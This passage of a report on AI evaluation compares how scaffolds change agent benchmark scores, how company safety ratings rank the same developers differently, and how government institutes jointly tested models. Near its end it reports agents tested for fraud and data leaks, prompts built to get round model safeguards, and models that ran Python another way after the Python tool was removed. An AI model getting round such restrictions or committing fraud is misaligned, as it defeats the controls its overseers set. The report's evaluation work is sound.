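With $p = 0.04$ for every item, this comes to 92%. If $p$ varies between items, agreement is higher by twice the variance of $p$. So two careful assessors with identical settings could disagree on 8% of the items. Their totals might still be almost the same, because the disagreements go in both directions.

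### How much the scaffold matters

The HELM tests are an easy case because each has a single prompt and a single answer. In agent tasks, a model uses tools over many steps, and an assessor makes many more choices about the setup.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They wanted to know whether two scaffolds would put the same models in the same order. For a benchmark with $n$ tasks, they define inter-scaffold reliability as

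$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ measures variation from one source. $\sigma_M^2$ is for lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is for how well particular tasks suit particular models. Both carry over between scaffolds because the models and tasks stay the same. $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is for how well particular scaffolds suit particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is for everything else. If $\rho$ is close to 1, changing the scaffold hardly changes the ranking, and if it is close to 0, a ranking from one scaffold gives almost no information about the ranking from another.

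The estimates run from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.15, the variation that changes with the scaffold is more than five times the variation that stays the same. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. They don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably do differ, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

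Scores can differ even when reliability in this sense is high. A scaffold that improves every model equally doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't lower $\rho$. Opus 4.5's score changed by 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard, which has the highest reliability of the nine benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues find that rankings of complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, are more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of the underlying models (0.148 to 0.841). A leaderboard that is a good guide to which product to buy can therefore be a poor guide to which company has the better model. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 can likewise be understood as measurements of two systems that contain the same model.

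Assessors can't resolve their disagreement by adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1. For Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks shrink the standard error, so two assessors with different scaffolds would measure the gap between their scores more precisely, but the gap would remain.

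Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga with more reassuring results for rankings. Across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, rankings stayed stable when the scaffold changed, but scores became harder to predict. Hardy and colleagues tested far fewer scaffolds, so their lowest figures may be too pessimistic. In both studies, scores were less dependable than rankings.

Leaderboard data are also patchy, since few models have run in every scaffold. Starace's own study, a controlled experiment, avoids much of this problem. It ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. Each model had three attempts at each question. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress,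 with the same model in every role. The third makes the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

The largest gap was 28 points. On the harder of the two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores leave out runs that failed because the test software couldn't read an error code from Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. That is unfair to the two planning scaffolds, which had most of these errors, but leaving the runs out could remove questions that were harder than average.

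ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the difference in scores is still a scaffold effect, but it doesn't show that planning caused it.

The effect varied a lot between models. On the same harder questions, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, that held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku (the weakest), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, because assessors will give them harder tasks.

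### Are agent tasks the problem?

Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, match those from independent runs. Together with the MMLU-Pro figures, this suggests that assessors mostly agree when the model only has to pick an answer, and disagree more when it has to act. Agreement on multiple-choice tests is to be expected, because they leave the assessor few decisions and a developer that exaggerated its score could quickly be caught.

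But some tests without tools have also produced large gaps. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Batzner and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one test and 48.8 in another on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, because the testers used different harnesses. Even on a multiple-choice test, testers must decide how to word the prompt and how to read the answer. GPQA Diamond scores may match partly because assessors have come to make these choices in similar ways.

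A scaffold can also make little difference. Starace cites a large 2026 study by Gringras that tested six frontier models on safety benchmarks. When the questions had the same format, the scaffold had only a small effect on how safe the models appeared.

The figures for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond compare scores that different organisations reported, whereas the scaffold studies vary the method on purpose to show how far scores could diverge if assessors chose different scaffolds. In practice, assessors might choose similar scaffolds and get similar results. There are few cases in which to check this, because outside reporting is scarcer for agent benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues find that the developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

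Scores on agent tasks therefore seem more sensitive to method. Published scores probably also diverge more often on these tasks, but this has not yet been established.

### Which number developers publish

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it has reached the top of the scale. The claim is defensible for Astra with OpenAI's own context management, which scored 99.9%. It would mislead anyone who compared Astra with a rival tested on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize published both scores and said that it was not claiming Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

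OpenAI could do this without looking for a friendlier assessor, because one assessor had given it two valid scores to choose from. Assessor shopping is even easier when a developer can also choose which of its results to submit to a leaderboard.

More often, developers publish a single number with little explanation. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. They found neither the temperature nor the maximum answer length in the developers' reports for any of these pairs. Outsiders reported more, but still only 16.6% of this information on average. Some of the missing settings may be in technical documents that the collection doesn't cover, so the gaps don't prove that anyone was hiding something. But without these settings, a reader who finds two different scores usually can't work out why they differ. With Astra,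 readers could see which score OpenAI had relied on because ARC Prize had published both and named the harness for each.

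## Company safety ratings that rank the same developers differently

A company safety rating combines judgements about testing, security, research, policies and openness, and the rater decides which of these to count. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that raters can therefore rank the same companies differently. They scored Meta's safety framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

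### What the ratings count

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the 12 companies that had published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Scores were low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34% for Anthropic.

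The study covers only the text of the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. Using only the frameworks makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out good practices that a company never promised and gives credit for promises it doesn't keep. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing those results. The study also discloses a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

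The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, which go well beyond frameworks to include benchmark results, rewards for reporting flaws, whistleblower protection and military use. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, and could choose how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or the average of a B and a D.

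Very small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's average fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, lowering its grade from C+ to C. The report's main table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both show the C, but the report's discussion of the results still lists a C+.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had collected actions that would improve safety and then judged companies by them. He launched the site by mid-May 2024 and later redid it from scratch, but it has not kept up with the field. The Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.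 When a reader asked why it showed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) instead measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can build on. It covers the data, the computing power, the model itself and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company can earn a point by openly describing a bad practice, so a high score does not show that its practices are safe.

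| Rating | What it counts | Evidence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains | Public material, plus a survey | Each expert chooses within a domain; domains count equally |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria in four dimensions | Safety frameworks only | Fixed for each criterion; dimensions count equally |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Seven categories of safety practice | Information about what companies do | Fixed, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning |
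| FMTI, 2025 | 100 indicators of disclosure | Reports from seven companies; the team's own search for six | One point per indicator |

Raters also differ in how they treat information that companies don't disclose. The Future of Life Institute leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. AI Lab Watch gives preparation for extreme security a weight of 12%, and no company scored above 5% on it.

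### How closely the rankings agree

Only five companies appear in all four ratings. This table ranks those five against each other, counting Google and Google DeepMind as the same company:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FMTI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
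| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Anthropic's place above Google in the last column is an inference from the order in which Wan and colleagues list the companies.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ equals 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For SaferAI's study and AI Lab Watch, the squared differences in rank add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.70. The study's correlation with the FMTI is also 0.70, because AI Lab Watch and the FMTI rank the developers in the same order. The Future of Life Institute's ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with each of the other three. The average over the six pairs is 0.85.

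Five companies are too few for this correlation to establish strong agreement. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.70 with any given ranking, so a random order would reach that level about 12% of the time. The agreement also comes mainly from the companies at the two ends of the table, Anthropic and xAI. Without them, the correlation between the study and AI Lab Watch is −0.5.

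The ratings also come from different dates. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as SaferAI's study, put xAI just ahead of Meta. Using that edition lowers the correlation between the two organizations' ratings from 0.90 to 0.70, so comparing ratings from different dates had overstated their agreement.

The raters are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its existential safety domain. Some of their agreement may therefore come from shared evidence.

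### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with sustainability ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six agencies that often disagree about the same companies. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of indicators and divides the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency counts a topic that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when both count a topic but assess it differently, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. Weight divergence arises when agencies attach different importance to the same topic.

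In a simplified form, suppose that raters $a$ and $b$ score the same company. Each gives topic $j$ an indicator value $I_j$ and a weight $w_j$. The gap between their ratings is then

$$R_a-R_b=\sum_{\text{shared}} w_{aj}(I_{aj}-I_{bj})+\sum_{\text{shared}}(w_{aj}-w_{bj})I_{bj}+\Big(\sum_{\text{only }a}w_{aj}I_{aj}-\sum_{\text{only }b}w_{bj}I_{bj}\Big)$$

The first sum is the divergence due to measurement, the second is due to weights, and the bracketed term is due to scope. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that more than half of the divergence between ESG ratings came from measurement, over a third from scope, and around a twentieth from weights. If AI ratings diverge for similar reasons, letting readers choose their own weights would remove little of the disagreement.

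They also found a rater effect: an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well on separate topics too.

AI Lab Watch publishes enough to show where DeepMind's lead over Meta comes from. These are the scores in a copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) dated 13 July, which gives DeepMind 21% overall, one point more than the figure in SaferAI's study:

| Category | Weight | DeepMind | Meta | Points added to DeepMind's lead |
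|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would rank higher under any weighting. The same is true of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's latest edition.

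In SaferAI's study, Meta and DeepMind score so closely that the weights do affect which one ranks higher. Meta leads in risk identification (23% to 22%), risk analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%). DeepMind leads (27% to 20%) in risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, DeepMind would be very slightly ahead. Meta's lead also depends on a few judgements. Moving the scores on two criteria of average weight by one 25-point step each would be enough to erase it.

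The two ratings differ partly because they cover different topics. AI Lab Watch counts safety research and planning, which have no close counterpart in the study. Together they account for 5.5 points of DeepMind's lead of about 16. The rest of the lead comes from topics that both raters cover in some form, mostly risk assessment.

Here the two raters looked at different evidence. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a model could cause a catastrophe, and it scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the 12 companies. AI Lab Watch, whose category starts from the principle that companies should test their models for dangerous abilities, gave Meta 1%. A company can have a well-written plan for assessing risk but do little of the work, or disclose little of it. DeepMind had the opposite profile, with more evidence of assessing risk in practice but a framework full of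 phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Whether this gap counts as a difference in measurement or in scope depends on how finely we divide the topics. If we treat risk assessment as one topic, promises and practice are two ways to measure it, and most of the gap comes from measurement. If we treat promises and practice as separate topics, nearly all of the gap comes from scope.

### Do the ratings complement each other?

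Stelling and colleagues argue that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. This is mostly right for the comparison with AI Lab Watch. Comparing Meta's two scores shows that its commitments look better than its practice, which neither score could show alone.

The Future of Life Institute's frameworks domain allows a closer comparison, because its four indicators are the same four dimensions that SaferAI uses. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute's own panel gave DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, three grade steps lower. SaferAI's study scored Meta one point higher than DeepMind.

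The panel may have given the most weight to risk treatment, the only dimension on which SaferAI scored DeepMind above Meta. But the panel also gave DeepMind and OpenAI the same C+, and no choice of weights would make them level in SaferAI's study, where OpenAI scores 7 to 23 points higher on all four dimensions. Each letter grade covers a range of scores, so the shared C+ may hide a smaller gap. The raters may also have read different versions of a framework, since companies revise them. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the two groups judged similar texts differently.

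The rater effect could be one reason. SaferAI's researchers scored one criterion at a time and recorded the passage that supported each score. Many of the institute's experts knew the research and testing of the companies they graded, and a good opinion of DeepMind's research could have improved their view of its framework. That would be hard to confirm while the individual grades are confidential.

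The panel's grades also changed between editions. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepMind and Meta the same D+ for their frameworks. A year later, DeepMind received a C and Meta a C−. In the edition between these two, the companies were three grade steps apart.

Differences in what the ratings measure can therefore explain the disagreement in overall scores, but not all of the disagreement about the frameworks. These differences are also hard for readers to see, because they usually see one number per company. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that assessors should report a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures separately, because a single safety score hides the differences between them. Rating companies this way would at least prevent a developer's promises from offsetting missing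 tests.

A developer could do well on all of these ratings at once. Meta, for example, could strengthen its framework, run more tests and publish more about both. But rewriting a framework costs far less than building a testing programme, and SaferAI rates only the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

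### What companies disclosed to the scorers

The FMTI has the best record of how AI companies respond to a rating, because its team has dealt with them over three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 |

In 2023, the team collected public information, scored it and let the companies object. In 2024, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, which it then discussed with company staff over several months. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. If companies received a point for each of those indicators, the 2024 average score would have been about 41 without the new disclosures.

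Much of the new information concerned the computing power used for training and how companies enforce their rules for users. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as several companies' explanations that they had not employed people to create training data. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half of their points from new disclosures. Companies also set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

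The average then fell by 17 points in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency deteriorated, and in some cases it clearly did. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025.

But the 2025 edition also replaced or merged many of the indicators, added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have lost points. The team also changed how it gathered evidence. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not supply a report, so the team searched for the information itself. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, possibly in part because it did not cooperate with the index. Meta's fell by 29 and Amazon's by only 2. Scoring the 2025 disclosures on the old indicators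 would show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

Companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher in 2025, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues also found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95.

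Companies have also disclosed information through the Future of Life Institute's survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported on the institute's behalf that five leading companies had taken part. In the 2026 edition, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, an unflattering fact that outsiders would have struggled to learn otherwise.

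Companies can also stop cooperating. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, the first it had missed since the index began. Mistral did not answer either, and came last. Mistral said the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anyone can download and modify Mistral's models, so its objection is reasonable for indicators such as protecting safeguards from later training. But releasing open models does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also release them, scored higher.

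### Have ratings changed safety practice?

Evidence from another industry suggests that ratings can change what companies do. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines how several hundred companies reacted to environmental ratings written for investors. Companies that got a poor first rating later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did, especially in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. The study measured toxic emissions, so the result reflects more than what the companies said about themselves.

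If AI developers behaved in the same way, the worst-rated should improve most. The Future of Life Institute's overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, give a rough check:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
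| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai scored lowest in summer 2025 and improved most by the winter. DeepSeek then lost most of its gain, and Z.ai lost about half. DeepSeek had no safety framework in any of the three editions, so changes in evidence and judgement probably explain part of its large rise and fall. The 2026 edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered a company's score even if its conduct had not changed.

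Meta is the most promising case of a company responding to its rating. It was the only company whose score rose in 2026, and the institute credits it with a fuller framework and more internal and external testing. The added testing is a change in practice, but no evidence links it to Meta's poor rating the year before. Approaching deadlines in American and European laws could also explain it, and the institute mentions those deadlines when it describes the new frameworks.

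Even while raters were assessing them, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−, and the panel judged the framework the most detailed. A company could reasonably conclude that it can give up a demanding commitment and still improve its grade by adding thresholds and reviews.

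No public case clearly shows an AI developer changing a safety practice, as opposed to a disclosure, because of a company rating. Wan and colleagues list the effects of their 2024 edition as standardised reports, internal processes for transparency and newly published information, none of which is a change in how a company tests or protects a model.

This is weak evidence that ratings have no such effect. A developer that tightened its security after a bad grade would have little reason to credit the rater, and might not announce the change. Chatterji and Toffel could compare rated companies with unrated ones, but raters cover nearly all the leading AI developers, so there is no similar unrated group. A better test would follow one recommendation, such as the institute's advice that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before making a model widely available within the company, and use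 internal records to establish when and why the company changed its practice.

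## Government institutes testing the same model together

Since late 2024, government institutes have been trying to run the same test on the same model. Any disagreement between them should be easier to trace than one between organizations that rate AI companies, which choose what to count.

### The American and British tests of 2024

The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024a) and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024b). They published a joint report on each test.

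Both institutes ran the models at the same temperature in simple scaffolds of the ReAct type. But each chose its own tasks and scoring rules and wrote up its own results:

| Model and subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hacking | 32.5% of 40 competition tasks | 90% of the easiest tasks, 36% at the next level |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, machine learning | Average score of 57% | Success rate of 5% |
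| o1, hacking | 45% of the same 40 tasks | 79% of the easiest tasks |
| o1, machine learning | Average score of 48% | Success rate of 2% |

In the hacking rows, a model solved a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

Partial credit seems to explain most of the apparent contradiction between the two institutes' machine-learning results. US AISI asked the models to improve existing AI systems and gave partial credit, on a scale where 0% was the unimproved system and 100% was the best human result. UK AISI set longer tasks, such as repairing a faulty training run, and counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 80%. If we apply the UK rule to Claude's average scores on the nine US tasks, only one task passes, and the US result falls from 57% to 11%. This check is rough because UK AISI applied its rule to single attempts, not averages.

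US AISI and UK AISI ranked o1 and Claude differently on hacking, but neither gap is large enough to count as divergence. In US AISI's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 tasks and Claude solved 35%. o1 solved every task that Claude solved and four more, but if the two models were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. On UK AISI's easiest tasks, o1 scored 79% and Claude 90%, a gap of about three tasks. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws.

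A single institute's figure could also change between reports. US AISI gave Claude 57% on machine learning tasks in the first report and 49% in the second, after raising the number of attempts at each task from 5 to 10 and the message limit from 60 to 100. The higher message limit should, if anything, have raised the score. The second report's table includes eight of the original nine tasks, and Claude scored lower on seven of them. The drop could be chance or an unnoticed effect of the new settings.

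Using different tasks broadened the testing and spared the developers duplicate tests. But without at least a few identical tasks, known as anchor tests, there is no direct way to measure how far the institutes agreed. Readers can't compare their biology findings at all because UK AISI did not publish its own. Both reports say that their results don't indicate whether a model is safe to release, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to choose between two official verdicts.

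### Three institutes, two benchmarks

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same benchmarks. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model, so they accepted benchmarks that were probably too easy for it. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test with some unanswerable questions that reveal whether a model makes up answers.

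| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the maximum answer length it allowed. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

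The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, or about two standard errors. The remaining gap may be because the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight worked examples and the British institute apparently did not.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American team refined a prompt that gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The British team gave basic instructions, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four examples. Their scores differed by up to 9.4 points. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score to what it does with an ordinary request, so the differences don't mean that any of the scores is wrong. The institutes found that reporting results for several prompting strategies helped them understand the model better.

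### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories that test blood, steel or drinking water have dealt with this problem for much longer, and they have standard terms for it. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same material, with the same method and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same material. The total variance of a single result is

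$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_L^2+\sigma_r^2$$

where $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance within them.

Suppose that five institutes each run the same benchmark twice on the same model:

| Institute | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| B | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| C | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| D | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| E | 60 | 62 | 61 |

Each institute's two runs differ by 2 points. The variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference, so $\sigma_r^2 = 2$. The variance of the five averages is 35, which includes $\sigma_r^2/2 = 1$ from noise within the institutes, because each average is based on only two runs. Subtracting that leaves $\sigma_L^2 = 34$. The total variance is 36, and 94% of it comes from differences between institutes.

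Institute C's results of 52 and 54 are so close that a reader who saw no others would probably trust them. Two runs by the same institute should differ by more than about 4 points only one time in 20, but for single runs by two different institutes that threshold is about 17 points. If C ran the benchmark a hundred more times, it would learn very precisely what its own setup produces, but not why B's scores are so much higher. When the between-laboratory share is this large, a second institute is far more useful than a second run, and the institutes should compare their settings before they publish.

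Scores from five institutes give only a rough estimate of this variance. The standard deviation of the institutes' averages is 5.9 points, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 3.5 to 17. The estimate is even less certain for Llama, which only three institutes tested. Even so, debugging clearly reduced the variance of the three GSM8K scores, which fell 93%, from 11.5 to 0.8, after one institute's score changed.

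Published margins of error usually leave out the variance between laboratories. US AISI and UK AISI explain that their error bars mostly reflect how results might have changed with different tasks, and in the o1 report they add that the error bars don't cover changes in agent design. Two institutes can therefore publish narrow error bars that don't overlap even if neither has made a mistake.

### Ten languages and many annotators

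The network held its second exercise in February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The exercise tested how well models handle harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran them all on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, with slightly different computing setups.

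Singapore's central role removed most of the variation in how the institutes ran the tests, but left variation in how people judged the answers. Each institute decided which answers were acceptable in one to three languages, so it is hard to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the institute. If the Japanese answers get worse marks than the French ones, the model may be less safe in Japanese, or the people marking the Japanese answers may be stricter.

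Vij and colleagues examined cases where an answer was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse. They attribute over 80% of these mismatches to real differences in what the model wrote, which leaves up to a fifth that may come from the annotators. Two institutes could check this more firmly by marking the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts.

The institutes also used one AI model to judge the answers in all ten languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while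 the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

Two institutes could mark the same answer differently and both be right, because laws differ between countries. The Canadian team noted that one prompt about violating copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described a violation in Canada, where protection of the poem ended in 2016. British law protects a writer's work for 20 years longer.

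### Shared settings and shared mistakes

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The American centre is not among them, although the group used the centre's version of a hacking benchmark.

Singapore led the half of the exercise that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in about 23%. Human annotators found agents harder to judge than chatbots and disagreed about basic questions, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

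The institutes also analysed the results differently. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Both figures are consistent with 89 passed tasks if Canada divided by all 156 tasks and France by about 148. France may have left out tasks that the annotators could not judge.

The UK led the other half, on hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), three members ran these tests: the EU's AI Office, the UK and Australia. They tested two more unnamed models, E and F, on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks. All three started with the same temperature, tools, number of attempts and limit on the text a model could process, then each changed some of these settings. The main analysis pooled the runs and estimated the effect of each setting but not of each institute,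 so it can't give a between-laboratory variance.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, which is surprising given how much scaffolds can change scores. But the change in tools was superficial. For example, when the testers removed the tool for running Python, Python stayed installed and the models ran it another way.

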